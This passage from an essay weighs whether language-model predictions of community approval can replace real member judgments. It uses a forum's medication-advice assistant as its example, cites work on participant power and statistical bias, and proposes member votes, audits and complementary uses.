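Some of the objections are practical. Models make things up, struggle with minority opinions and keep reflecting attitudes from when they were trained. Validation can test for these problems directly. If members' attitudes to privacy change after a data leak, new held-out judgments will show whether the model's predictions are out of date.

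Other objections would remain even if the technology were perfect. Participants can withhold their data, opt out, complain or resist. Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing participants with models transfers some of these powers to the developer and destroys others. For example, a forum member on a panel might refuse to answer the dizziness question and ask why the assistant is handling medication at all. Even an accurate prediction of the verdict on the reply would leave out that challenge.

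They also argue that researchers understand a participant's answer partly by imagining themselves in her place. If an alien wandered into a laboratory, nudged the mouse and registered a two on a seven-point scale, nobody would know whether the two expressed a preference. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a model's answers as the model's own opinions. It is less serious for the forum, where the model predicts what human members would say and the moderators can ask some of them what they meant.

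The objection about power applies to the last step of the forum's argument, from predicted approval to a rule. The evidence needed for that step is a decision by the members. They could vote to let the moderators act on predictions for routine replies for six months, on condition that the moderators publish every prediction they use and that any 50 members can force a real vote. An endorsement test cannot replace the members' decision, because members who reject a verdict in a test have no power to stop it. Agnew and colleagues leave room for members to delegate in this way. They accept that people may want to give up their role as participants, but say that a representative process would ask them first.

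### Compared with a small panel, or with nobody

Defenders of prediction can reply that these standards would also rule out most existing practice. Nobody authorised the developer who guesses what users want, and the other 9,980 members did not authorise a panel of 20 volunteers to speak for them. The forum also cannot hold a three-day event about each of the thousands of replies its assistant gives.

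This argument is partly right about accuracy. If the true approval rate is 70%, the rate among 20 randomly chosen members will be off by about eight points on average. A model with the same average error is as good as that panel for a single reply, and it can cover every reply. But the model can do worse than panels when moderators average over many replies. The panels' errors are random, so over 50 replies with a different panel each time, the average approval rate would typically be off by only about one point. If the model overestimates approval by eight points every time, its average will still be eight points too high.

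Checking the predictions against real judgments can remove that bias, but Hullman and colleagues report that the predictions then add little precision. In one study, adding 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human decisions was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions. In another, with 100 human answers, the gain was up to 14%. The researchers ask whether someone with enough human answers to measure the bias might be just as happy with those answers alone.

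The defence is therefore most persuasive for the many replies that nobody would otherwise ask members about. Members can decide whether the average error in an audit is small enough for routine matters.

A prediction can also be useful without replacing anyone's judgment. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that models can complement human participants but not replace them. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to collect arguments for people to consider, though they had no data to test whether the arguments reflect those real citizens would make. The forum's moderators could have the model list reasons for and against the dizziness reply, then let members add any that are missing. They could also choose replies for members to discuss where the model predicts disagreement, and add a few at random to catch any that it wrongly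 predicts everyone will like.
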